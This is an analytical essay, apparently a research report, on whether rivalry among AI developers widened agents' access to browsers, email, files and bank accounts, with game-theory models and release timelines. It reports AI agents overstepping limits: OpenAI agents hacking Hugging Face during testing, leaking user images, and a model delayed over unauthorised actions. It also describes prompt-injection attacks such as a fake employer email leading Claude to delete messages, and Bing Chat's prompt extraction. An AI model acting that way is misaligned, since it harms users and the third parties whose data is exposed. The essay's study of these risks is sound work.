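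When g is greater than L, both developers now earn more if both open than if both restrict. With L at 1 and g at 2, each earns 6 instead of 5. Neither would want to go back to mutual restriction, so this isn't a race to the bottom between them. It also isn't a collective action problem in Askell and colleagues' sense, which requires companies to be better off if they all cooperate. If g is only 0.5, each earns 4.5 and the dilemma returns. Both developers loosen their limits in either case, so an outside observer can't tell from the loosening alone which game they are playing.

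The condition that g exceeds L also counts only the developers' gains and losses. Suppose each of two developers causes an expected harm of 10 by opening and bears a fifth of it, so L is 2, and g is 3. Together the developers gain 2 by opening, while other people bear 16 of harm. Wider access would be worth it overall only if users gained more than 14 beyond what they paid. If better safeguards cut the expected harm from each developer to 1, L falls to 0.2, the developers together gain 5.6, and others bear only 1.6. That would still count as erosion in the strict sense, because restricted agents do no harm in the game, but most people would probably accept the trade.

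In practice, restricted agents do some harm because they make mistakes that current information would prevent. A model working from memory can give last year's tax threshold with no sign that it is out of date. An agent acts on many such facts, so its chance of making a mistake grows. Suppose a task depends on ten facts, each with an independent 10% chance of having changed since the training cutoff. An agent relying on memory has about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong. If looking them up cuts the error rate to 1% each, that chance drops to about 10%. Live access also lets an agent check the results of its own actions, such as whether the airline confirmed the seat or charged the card twice.

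These numbers are illustrative, and the benefit would be smaller if the agent often found unreliable pages or an attacker's instructions. Some of the benefit also doesn't require live access, since a stored index that the developer updates every night would contain the new tax threshold.

Private data can prevent mistakes too, since an agent that sees a calendar is less likely to double-book its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge the user's intentions better. They still thought such a design would be less safe, because it violates the principle of least privilege and gives attackers more to steal.

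Like Gwern, they expected that products requiring a person to approve every action would lose to less safe ones, unless the person approved actions without really reviewing them. They were still optimistic, because developers have other ways to keep control. Software can monitor an agent and stop it when it crosses a set threshold, auditors can examine its record, and designers can make its actions reversible. For example, an agent that moves files to a recoverable folder needs fewer approvals than one that erases them.

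OpenAI's dots partly follow this pattern. Users can write rules about when a dot must ask, but changing a password or permanently deleting data always requires the user's explicit consent, according to Business Standard. That could protect users better than constant prompts if people pay more attention to a few serious questions than to hundreds of trivial ones.

A new safeguard still has to be in place before the old one is lifted. In the retention dispute, some of Anthropic's customers got an exemption from the old safeguard in September, while the replacement was still rolling out in November. Competition gave both companies a reason to build a better system, but it also gave Anthropic a reason to exempt customers before that system was fully rolled out.

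### How rivals can keep to a limit

Even where opening does tempt each developer, companies can sometimes hold one another to a standard while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make this easier:

- Each company trusts the others to keep to the standard.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone keeps to it.
- A company that keeps to it alone loses little.
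- A company that breaks it alone gains little.
- All of them lose a lot if everyone breaks it.

In their model, a company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. The company earns a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. In the original two-developer game with L at 1, these are 5, 2, 7 and 4. Restricting is then worth 2 + 3p and opening is worth 4 + 3p. Opening is better by 2 whatever p is, so trust makes no difference.

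If the payoffs change, a developer's best choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose L rises to 4, perhaps because courts award more damages, and g is 2. Each developer earns 5 if both restrict and 3 if both open. If only one opens, it earns 4 and the other earns 2. Each now does best by matching the other, so it will restrict if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to restrict. A credible public commitment could be enough to keep both restricting.

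Repeated competition also helps keep the limits in place, because a developer can retaliate if its rival breaks them. In the case where L is 1 and there is no g, suppose each developer keeps its limits until the other breaks them, then opens access for good. A developer that breaks them first gains 2 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. It therefore does at least as well by keeping its limits if the chance of another round is always at least two thirds. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, that chance must be at least about 82%. Cooperation should therefore be easier on limits that rivals can see, such as the approval prompts in a released product, than on what an agent can reach during training.

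Askell and colleagues warned that real companies may also disagree about what counts as breaking an agreement. They compared two self-regulation schemes. The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggested this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful penalties. If so, purely voluntary agreements on agents' access may not last.

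### What customers can't see or don't pay for

Buyers can reward isolation only if they can tell whether they are getting it. A buyer comparing two agents can count the approval prompts but can't inspect the sandbox. Contracts help less than they seem to. Fish (2026) points out in *Alex Karp was right* that AI companies' agreements give customers ownership of their inputs and outputs but don't specify who owns the reasoning tokens, the text a model generates in between. An agent's reasoning may repeat much of what it has read. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities can access the servers.

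Defenders of market discipline can reply that buyers don't have to rely on a developer's claims about its limits. A bank that stores its records in its own cloud account under its own keys can control who reads them, and auditors or certification schemes could check other limits for smaller customers. This is a good reply for the data that large companies hand over, but it doesn't apply to limits in a developer's training or testing, where the customer holds no records.

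Harm to third parties is a more serious problem, because they aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. By late September more than 35 million people a week were using OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work, compared with about 5 million for Codex alone in June, Business Standard reported. The figures cover different products, so they aren't a proper measure of growth, but nothing in them suggests that customers left over the incident. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users came only days before those figures, too late to affect them much.

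Liability is the usual answer to harm of this kind, since it makes a company compensate people who never bought anything from it. Askell and colleagues saw several obstacles. It was unclear in 2019 who was liable when an autonomous system harmed the public, some harms are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and a company can't pay more than it has. Because of this last obstacle, even a perfect liability law can fail to deter a company. Suppose opening brings a 1% chance of causing 1,000 in damage, and the company would be bankrupt after paying 200. The expected harm is 10, but the company expects to pay only 2. That is less than the 3 it gains by opening alone in the original game, so it opens. Compulsory insurance would help, but Askell and colleagues noted that a large enough disaster could also exceed what an insurer could pay.

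Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market discipline depends on tracing harm to its source. People can usually link a crash to a car, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. The harms of social media are still disputed among researchers. In that market, Narayanan and Kapoor thought TikTok had pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, and that market forces had failed to align profit with the public good. Some harms caused by agents are probably easy to trace and others hard. Users notice deleted files more readily than leaked addresses, so market pressure should do more to prevent destructive mistakes than to prevent leaks.

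Market discipline may also come too late. A company with a 5% chance of a disaster each year has an 86% chance of getting through three years without one, and by then it may have taken customers from more careful rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't give a system important work until it has proved itself on less important work, so dangerous products should fail while the stakes are low. This should catch agents that fail often, but it may miss attackers who wait until the stakes are higher.

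They also allow an exception for a company so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They propose preventing such a concentration of power. For agents, this would mean keeping several developers in the market, even though people who fear a race worry partly about having more competitors.

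## How has the access that developers give their agents changed since 2021?

In 2021, OpenAI gave a research model access to the live web, but only to search and follow links. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling agents that could read a customer's email, operate websites and keep working while the customer slept. Both companies also added limits on access during this period.

### OpenAI's 2021 warning about web access

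OpenAI built WebGPT by training GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. The model used the live web both in training and when answering, so Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) considered in *WebGPT* what it might do to real sites. If it could fill in forms, for example, it could edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer and then cite the article. Training reinforced whatever scored well, so if the model happened to do this, it would probably learn to repeat it.

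The researchers thought the risk was very low because WebGPT could only send queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to get around those restrictions. But they argued that as models become more capable, developers should face a higher burden of proof before giving them web access, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests to catch early any model that exploited its access. In its post about the model, OpenAI added that it was working on internal safeguards.

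A commenter on LessWrong's *WebGPT* page pointed out that following links can do harm, because fetching a page changes something on many real sites even though it isn't supposed to. According to the commenter, browsers cut back on fetching links in advance partly because people had found themselves logged out or their files deleted. This risk matters much more for an agent that browses through its user's logins than for a model that only looks things up.

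WebGPT couldn't fill in forms, and this restriction reassured Nakano and colleagues about its safety. Filling in forms is now one of the main things that browser agents do, so the safety case for those agents has to rest on something else. The researchers' principle that evidence of safety should grow along with access is a fair test of the later releases.

### From no browsing to agents that are always on

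When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it could not browse the web, and its training data ended in 2021. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services. In May it gave paying subscribers live browsing through Bing, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* (2023).

OpenAI withdrew browsing on 3 July, about a week after people noticed that it could get around paywalls. ChatGPT sometimes supplied the full text of a page when a user asked for it. OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners" (Digital Trends, 2023), and its help article gave the same reason (CMSWire, 2023). Browsing returned in September, this time following the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. OpenAI was therefore willing to remove a feature that people were paying for, but it did so to protect publishers. We can't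 infer from this whether it would have done the same to protect users from prompt injection.

Tools that run code started out more restricted. ChatGPT's first such tool, in 2023, had no internet access. The cloud version of Codex also had no internet access when OpenAI launched it in May 2025. The next month, OpenAI let users turn on internet access but left it off by default.

Anthropic opened access in a different order. In October 2024, it let developers try "computer use", in which Claude operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. It added web search in March 2025 and announced connectors in May under the title "Claude can now connect to your world". That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which combined a browser with a terminal for running commands. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual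 computer that OpenAI hosts, its terminal has limited network access, and the user must approve sensitive steps such as paying.

In 2026 agents gained access to more private data and needed less attention from users. Anthropic's *Release notes* give the dates of its changes. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, launched in January with access to files on the user's computer. It could run scheduled tasks from February and operate the user's screen from March. From July it could run in the cloud, so scheduled tasks continued even when all the user's devices were off. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June, joins a company's Slack channels, monitors them and acts on its own. Anthropic released a proactive agent called Claude Duet in October. OpenAI released dots in September, and its *ChatGPT release notes* for the same day announced automations that start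 automatically when something changes in a connected app.

| Date | What the developer opened | Default at launch | Safeguard | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | WebGPT: live search and links | Research model only | No access to forms | – |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT: live browsing | Beta for paying subscribers | – | Withdrawn in July, back in September |
| March 2025 | Claude: web search | Off until the user turns it on | Citations, so that users can check answers | – |
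| May 2025 | Claude: connectors | User connects each service | User chooses the services | Employers can restrict single tools from May 2026 |
| June 2025 | Codex (cloud): internet access | Off | User can limit it to chosen sites | – |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent: browser and terminal | User starts each task | Approval for sensitive steps, limited network in the terminal | – |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome: the user's own browser | Asks before high-risk actions | Financial and some other sites blocked | Approves automatically and can open financial sites if the user agrees |
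| January 2026 | Claude Cowork: local files | Preview for one plan | Isolated virtual machine | On more plans within days, in the cloud from July |
| July 2026 | Claude: sending mail and changing files in Microsoft 365 | Off until administrators consent and enable it | Teams chats stay read-only | – |
| August 2026 | Claude Code: acting without approvals | On for most plans | Automatic check of each action | – |
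| September 2026 | Dots: ongoing work across connected apps | Off for Enterprise customers | User's explicit consent for permanent deletion | On for Enterprise customers by December |

Of these steps, only the withdrawal of browsing in 2023 removed a form of access completely. When developers later changed a default, they usually allowed more access. This pattern may partly reflect the sources, because companies write release notes to advertise features and have less reason to announce restrictions.

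Access to financial accounts has opened up especially fast. In August 2025 Anthropic barred its browser pilot from financial sites. In November 2026 it began letting paying customers in the US link their bank, credit card and investment accounts to Claude. OpenAI had opened a similar feature to free users in the US a month earlier. The companies present these features as a way to see balances and ask questions about spending, which requires less access than operating a bank's website. But data can be stolen through read access alone, and a bank statement is more sensitive than most of what a browser shows.

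### Claude for Chrome, from pilot to general release

Anthropic's browser extension lets Claude see the page in the user's browser, click, type and fill in forms, using any account the user is logged in to. Anthropic published attack rates at several stages of the extension's release, so readers can track the safeguards along with the access.

Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Claude asked before it published anything, bought anything or shared personal data. It couldn't open sites for financial services, adult content or pirated material, and users could revoke its access to any other site. They could also choose an experimental "autonomous mode" with fewer interruptions.

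Anthropic tested the extension in autonomous mode on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, the attacker posed as the user's employer in an email requesting that messages be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking. New safeguards stopped that attack and reduced the overall success rate to 11.2%. The safeguards also cut the rate from 35.7% to zero on a smaller set of attacks designed for browsers, such as those using form fields that only an agent can see.

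Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be sensible to release such an agent. Anthropic's position was fairly similar. It said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and wanted the rates much closer to zero. It also advised pilot users to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information.

Access then widened quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the company expanded the pilot to 10,000 users on 16 September and admitted the rest of the waitlist on 29 September. It extended access to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to everyone on a paid plan on 18 December. The agent also became able to work across several tabs in September. In November, users gained the ability to schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again.

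With the November expansion, Anthropic published results from a stronger test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and got 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model, 1.4% of attacks succeeded with the improved safeguards, compared with 7.6% with the original pilot's safeguards. The older and smaller models did slightly worse with the same improved safeguards, at 1.9% to 2.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

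Anthropic made its Claude in Chrome extension generally available in the second half of 2026. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that Claude would now approve actions it judged safe, unless the user turned this off. A separate AI classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Claude still asks before buying something or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Financial sites are no longer blocked, but Claude asks for permission before opening one. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, medical information or sensitive work accounts.

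By then, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company replaced the test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. Of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded without the extra safeguards and none succeeded with all of them on. Among recent models with all safeguards on, Claude Fable 5 had the highest success rate, 0.3%, and Anthropic classed all of those successes as low-severity.

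Anthropic also tested older safeguards against newer attacks, and the results are more worrying than the headline figures. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the model alone, then the share that succeeded with that period's safeguards added.

| Safeguards from | On the tests of the time | On the next set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 23.6% → 11.2% | 13.8% → 10.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
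| November 2025 | 8.0% → 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 17.6% → 16.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Second half of 2026 | 3.8% → 0% (Claude Opus 5) | Not yet known |

The August safeguards blocked about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only about a fifth in the November test. The November safeguards blocked more than four fifths at first, but later only about a twentieth. If each attack were independent, a user whose agent encountered 50 of the attacks from the November test would have had a roughly even chance of at least one succeeding. Just four of the later attacks would have carried the same risk.

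This comparison is somewhat unfair to the old safeguards. Anthropic changed its grading method and the model's settings between the tests. Professional testers also look for attacks that get past existing defences, so old defences will tend to score badly against a new set of attacks. But real attackers do the same. The current figure of zero means that Claude withstands the attacks Anthropic knows about, and the 1.4% from November 2025 likewise measured little more than its resistance to the attacks known then. Anthropic says much the same when it calls prompt injection "a moving target".

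### Limits that developers added

Developers have tightened some limits since 2025. A few of the new restrictions, including Codex's default sandbox and Anthropic's fix to Claude's page-reading tool, apply to everyone. Since August 2026, Claude's memory has left out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user asks to include them.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is optional, and most of the other new controls are for employers. In December 2025 Anthropic let administrators list the sites that Claude in Chrome may and may not visit. By May 2026 they could also decide which staff may use each connector and which of its tools they may use. In August Anthropic added an optional scan of third-party add-ons for malicious content. In November it let companies run its managed agents on their own machines and keep the passwords and session history there.

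Some products have opposite defaults for companies and consumers. On Enterprise plans, Claude in Chrome is off until an administrator turns it on. If the organisation has enabled Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, the tool still can't open any site until an owner permits specific sites or changes the default. Someone with a personal subscription can install it and let it approve its own actions within a few minutes. This fits the earlier evidence that business buyers have more influence over developers than consumers do, although the difference may also arise because employers have administrators who can manage such settings and most households don't.

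New access can also weaken an existing limit without removing it. Cowork originally ran in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent from reaching anything on the real one except the files it has permission to use. Two months later, Anthropic gave subscribers the option to let Claude point and click on their actual screen. The virtual machine can't do much to confine an agent that can also use the computer outside it.

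### What happens when a sandbox cannot start

GitLab, which hosts software projects, sells a platform on which agents work on customers' code. Its default limits on these agents seem strict. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the standard setup automatically runs agents in a sandbox, using software that Anthropic developed. Inside it, an agent can't read the keys that give access to other computers, and can contact only GitLab's own services and the machine it is running on.

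The sandbox needs certain software and system privileges. If either is missing, the agent runs without the sandbox, and GitLab prints a warning in the job's log. The customer's network rules also stop applying, so the agent can reach sites that an administrator has forbidden. GitLab, which calls these agent jobs "flows", says the fallback "ensures flows continue to execute".

An administrator can require the sandbox, so that a job fails if it can't create one. Individual projects can't turn this requirement off in their settings. But GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for every project, because the system only checks for a command with the right name, and a project that supplies its own software image controls what that command does. GitLab recommends also restricting the network outside the sandbox, for example with a firewall, which would still work if the sandbox didn't.

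A project's settings can also widen the sandbox, unless an administrator forbids it. One setting lets the agent reach a recommended list of more than 100 domains, including code repositories and the storage services of Amazon and Google. Developers need these for ordinary work, but an attacker could also rent Amazon storage and have stolen files sent there. GitLab leaves the setting off by default and warns about this risk.

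The company's preference for keeping jobs running is understandable. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records that on 3 June 2026, agents in new projects with the default setup couldn't start if sandboxing, a recommended protection, was on. A change to the default settings had required a type of connection that the sandbox didn't support. Some customized setups kept working, and GitLab rolled out a fix after a few hours. Incidents like this give customers a reason to turn a sandbox off even if no rival offers anything better.

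### What developers disclose about their safeguards

The *AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. All 30 were highly autonomous, publicly available, general-purpose and either popular or made by a major company. They are 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For each agent, the index records what was public as of 31 December 2025 in 45 fields, 8 of which concern safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitLab publish more than most developers.

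Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty, which is 56%. The gaps were largest for business platforms (66%) and browser agents (60%), and smaller for chat products (44%). Staufer and colleagues found these safeguards described in public:

| Safeguard or evidence | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on the tools' permissions and actions | 8 |
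| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one. Nine agents had no documented guardrails.

Perplexity's Comet browser, one of the most autonomous agents in the *Index*, shows how little information outsiders may have about an agent's safety. After a user makes a request, Comet proceeds on its own, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops for approval at sensitive steps. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no sandbox, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack Comet, including one that extracted data from connected services.

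These counts measure disclosure. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and an empty field means they found nothing public, so some of the other 21 agents may well have a sandbox. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% responded, and four companies made substantive comments. A company with a good sandbox would seem to have good reason to mention it, so the silence is weak evidence that some companies have none.

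The *Index* also can't show whether protection has got better or worse, because the 2024 edition used different criteria and covered many more systems in less depth. The researchers treat the new edition as a revision. It does show that autonomy was already common. On some business platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent, which then runs with no person involved. Bengio and colleagues write that agents' autonomy rose along with the number of releases during 2025.

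### Which steps count as erosion

The clearest case of erosion is the expansion of Claude for Chrome in November and December 2025. Subscribers who installed it got an agent that could act through their logins. Anthropic was then describing a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk, and later tests showed that skilled attackers could succeed far more often than that. The September expansion to 10,000 users is probably another case. It exposed ten times as many people within three weeks, and its release notes list new features but no new attack success rate.

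The pilot in August also raised the risk, though only for the 1,000 people who had signed up to test the agent. Anthropic couldn't have learned how the agent behaved on real websites without letting people use it on them. Erosion on that scale seems reasonable in exchange for the evidence, provided that the developer waits for the evidence before expanding access. Anthropic waited three weeks before the first expansion.

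The 2026 general release probably does not erode the limits on access compared with the December 2025 version. On the same set of attacks, the success rate fell from 16.7% to 0.3% or less. That drop leaves room for more users and fewer approvals, although access to financial sites could make each successful attack more harmful. These figures come from Anthropic, whose two earlier sets of safeguards performed poorly against the next round of attacks. If that happens again, the release will look much worse in a year.

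WebGPT's browsing wasn't erosion either, because the model was weak and could do very little on the sites it visited. The internet option in Codex wasn't erosion, at least as OpenAI shipped it, because the agent stayed offline unless a user turned on access. Judging by Anthropic's figures, Claude Code's automatic approvals weren't erosion, though the earlier reservations about those figures still apply.

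GitLab's fallback makes a new limit incomplete, but its agents are still safer with a sandbox that usually works than they were with none. The fallback would contribute to erosion if customers gave the agents more valuable secrets because they believed the sandbox was always there.

Several important steps can't be judged yet. The reason OpenAI gave for withdrawing browsing in 2023 was about publishers, so it doesn't show how easily a web page could hijack ChatGPT at the time. Administrators who consent to the Microsoft 365 tools accept the risk of an agent that can send mail, but their consent doesn't make the agent harder to fool. In October 2026 Anthropic turned on auto mode by default in Claude Science, its product for researchers, which lets the agent run code and call connectors without asking at every step. Anthropic's published test of auto mode used commands in Claude Code, and a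 check that detects dangerous commands may not detect damaging changes to a laboratory's data.

Always-on agents are the hardest to assess. They combine private data, outside messages and the ability to act, and they often work when nobody is watching. Dots have some limits that older agents lacked, but the products are only a few months old, too short a time for rare failures to show up.

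## Did rivalry cause the wider access, or would it have come anyway?

Several companies gave their agents wider access at about the same time. They may have been racing, or their models may all have become good enough to handle email and browsers just as customers started wanting this. To tell which, we need events that are likely if the companies were racing and unlikely otherwise. For example, a company might open access soon after a rival does and earlier than it had planned, cut a safeguard to meet a launch date, or name a competitor in its documents as a reason for widening access.

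The timing of a launch is weak evidence that rivalry caused it. Suppose a company had an 80% chance of launching an agent this autumn if it ignored its rivals, and a 95% chance if it was racing them. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the launch, raise the probability of a race only from 50% to 54%. If the company removed a safeguard the week after a rival's launch, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would rarely happen without a race.

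Rivalry could also lead a company to launch a product a few months earlier without making it less safe. The earlier launch would count as erosion only if the product had less protection, or less evidence of reliability, than it would have had if the company had waited.

### Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine that used a model from OpenAI, on 7 February 2023. It searched the live web, which ChatGPT couldn't do at the time, and cited the pages it used. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before, but didn't open it to the public until late March.

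Microsoft's executives were open about competing with Google. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told the launch audience that "the race starts today". He told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Another executive said each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue.

Internal messages are better evidence than public boasts, which are partly marketing. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, New York Times, 2023) reported that the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace had emailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later, because the company that starts first tends to win in the long run. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against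 rushing its model into Bing before training it further.

Within about a day of the launch, a student got Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) then showed that instructions planted in a web page could affect Bing Chat when it read the page through Microsoft's Edge browser, and that it would try to coax personal details out of the user. This was an early demonstration of prompt injection through a web page, a risk that chatbots without web access don't face. In long conversations, Bing Chat also became hostile or declared its love for the user. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. It began relaxing that limit within days and kept live search throughout.

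Rivalry almost certainly affected when Microsoft launched Bing Chat, and probably how much testing it did first. It is much less clear that rivalry was necessary for chatbots to get live search. OpenAI had built WebGPT, a model that searched the web, in 2021. Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that searched the internet, to the American public in August 2022, and the start-ups Perplexity and You.com released similar products that December. Without Microsoft's contest with Google, people would probably still have had chatbots with live search during 2023, perhaps with fewer unpleasant surprises.

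Microsoft also gained little of what it wanted by going first. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that Bing's share of worldwide search had risen by less than one percentage point since the launch. The pressure may still have been real, because companies act on what they expect to gain. But a result like that gives a company less reason to hurry next time.

### Muse and Dots

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. It can use a person's Facebook Marketplace and Instagram content in its responses, and it connects to Gmail, calendars and other websites through a browser, according to The Business Times' *Meta's new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. People downloaded it more than 902,000 times in six days. Within two weeks it had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app on Apple's US store (RTTNews' *Meta's Muse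 AI Agent Surges To Top Of U.S. App Store* (2026)).

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse, with links to more than 4,000 apps. The press treated it as a reply, and *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) described it as meant to take on Muse. OpenAI's executives encouraged the comparison with veiled criticisms of how Meta handles its users' data, according to Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead cited demand, introducing dots as "the thing you've asked for the most" (Siegler, *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, 2026). He would probably have said that whether or not demand was the main reason, since few chief executives present a new product as a response to a competitor's.

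Three weeks is too short to build a product like this from nothing. OpenAI announced it at its annual developer conference, where people would expect a large announcement anyway. The links to apps came from OpenAI's existing plugin system, and the company had been selling agents with their own browsers since January 2025, when it released Operator, the predecessor of ChatGPT Agent. Muse could have affected the final decisions, such as what to include at launch, but it can't have been the origin of dots. But OpenAI may have known or guessed much earlier what Meta was building.

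Demand for such agents also came before either product. In February 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks, in *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, called the open-source agent OpenClaw a phenomenon and thought its users were getting value from it. Thoughtworks had restricted OpenClaw on its own systems because the agent requests so many permissions, but it doubted the restriction could last indefinitely if such agents proved as productive as their advocates claimed. OpenAI and Meta could each have seen this demand and responded to it independently.

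The download figures may partly reflect advertising rather than demand. Meta increased its advertising for Muse on 16 September, and downloads rose 73% that day (IT之家's *仅用 22 天*). At times, Muse took up as much as half of Meta's advertising for itself. Advertising can't explain why people kept the app, though. After a week, 30% of US users were still using Muse, compared with an average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to UA.News' *Meta's Muse reached 10.2 million US downloads in 40 days*. Muse is free within limits, so price may have been part of the appeal.

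The day before it announced dots, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model, after researchers raised concerns about its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions (TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026)). Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra instead. If beating Meta had outweighed everything else, OpenAI would presumably have used the stronger model. But it still launched an always-on agent during a bad week for confidence in its models, so the delay doesn't show that it had stopped competing on access.

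### The slow extension to more users

At first, individuals could get dots only on plans that started at $100 a month. OpenAI extended them to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, 64 days after the launch. Altman had said access was restricted at first because dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited release would help everyone learn how people used them. OpenAI credited the December extension to more efficient models (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). The UK and much of Europe also had to wait because regulatory approval took longer there.

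OpenAI doesn't seem to have rushed to match Muse, which had been free from the beginning and had about 10.9 million downloads after 40 days, while OpenAI was still charging $100 a month. But if computing power was the constraint, the delay is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because even a company desperate to compete can't serve customers without enough computers. The efficiency explanation is plausible because an agent that works around the clock uses far more computing power than a chatbot. However, that explanation comes from OpenAI, and cheaper operation explains only why the company could extend access, not why it wanted to.

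The December changes also gave dots more access. Plus subscribers in the US could use dots with ChatGPT Wallet, which completes purchases after the user approves them, and a dot could now sign in to websites through a password manager. According to Ortiz, a free trial for enterprise customers ends on 13 January, when dots will be on by default. She sees the trial as an attempt to get companies hooked. A monopolist might offer a free trial too, since it would also profit from new customers.

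### How their safeguards compare

Anthropic entered the same market in October with Claude Duet, which it offered to a waitlist of US subscribers. Duet appears to be the strictest of these products, at least as described, whereas it should have been the loosest if each company had cut protections to beat the last. The table draws on TechSpot's reporting, Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), which mostly repeat the developers' claims.

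| | Dots | Muse | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Its own cloud computer and browser | Its own cloud computer and browser | Its own cloud computer and browser |
| Purchases | Need approval | Need approval | Need approval every time |
| Other actions | A separate check before follow-up actions | Approval before sending or publishing | Approval for sensitive messages and deletion, plus a separate check |
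| Work when the user is away | Unrequested research uses read-only tools | Continues until it needs approval | Follows the same approval rules |
| Actions left out entirely | Changing passwords | None listed | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, using someone else's account |

Dots and Muse look similar by these measures. Users of dots can also set a spending limit. A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, but a dot can also make approved purchases without this check by using a card already saved on a shop's website (Tom's Guide). The magazine therefore advises users to set one rule for all spending.

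Approvals protect people only if they understand what they have approved. YouTuber Matt Robb asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. He first thought it had acted without permission, but he had chosen "allow always" while believing Muse would ask again, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. Inc. columnist Jason Aten found that Muse had read his text messages, although he believed he had refused access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten answered that even if he had somehow switched it on, a design that surprises people like this is bad. I find his answer convincing, and it applies to any product with a permanent approval button, including ChatGPT, which has an "allow all" setting for individual apps.

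Muse differs more clearly in what it does with data. Meta trains its models on what users put into the app unless they turn this off. It can also read what is stored on each user's cloud computer, though it has promised a version by the end of the year that would make this technically impossible. Wired found from Muse's internal instructions that the app builds a page on every person in the user's life, including relatives, friends and colleagues, with birthdays and a history of the relationship (Infobae). Those people never agreed to this, and many may never have used Muse.

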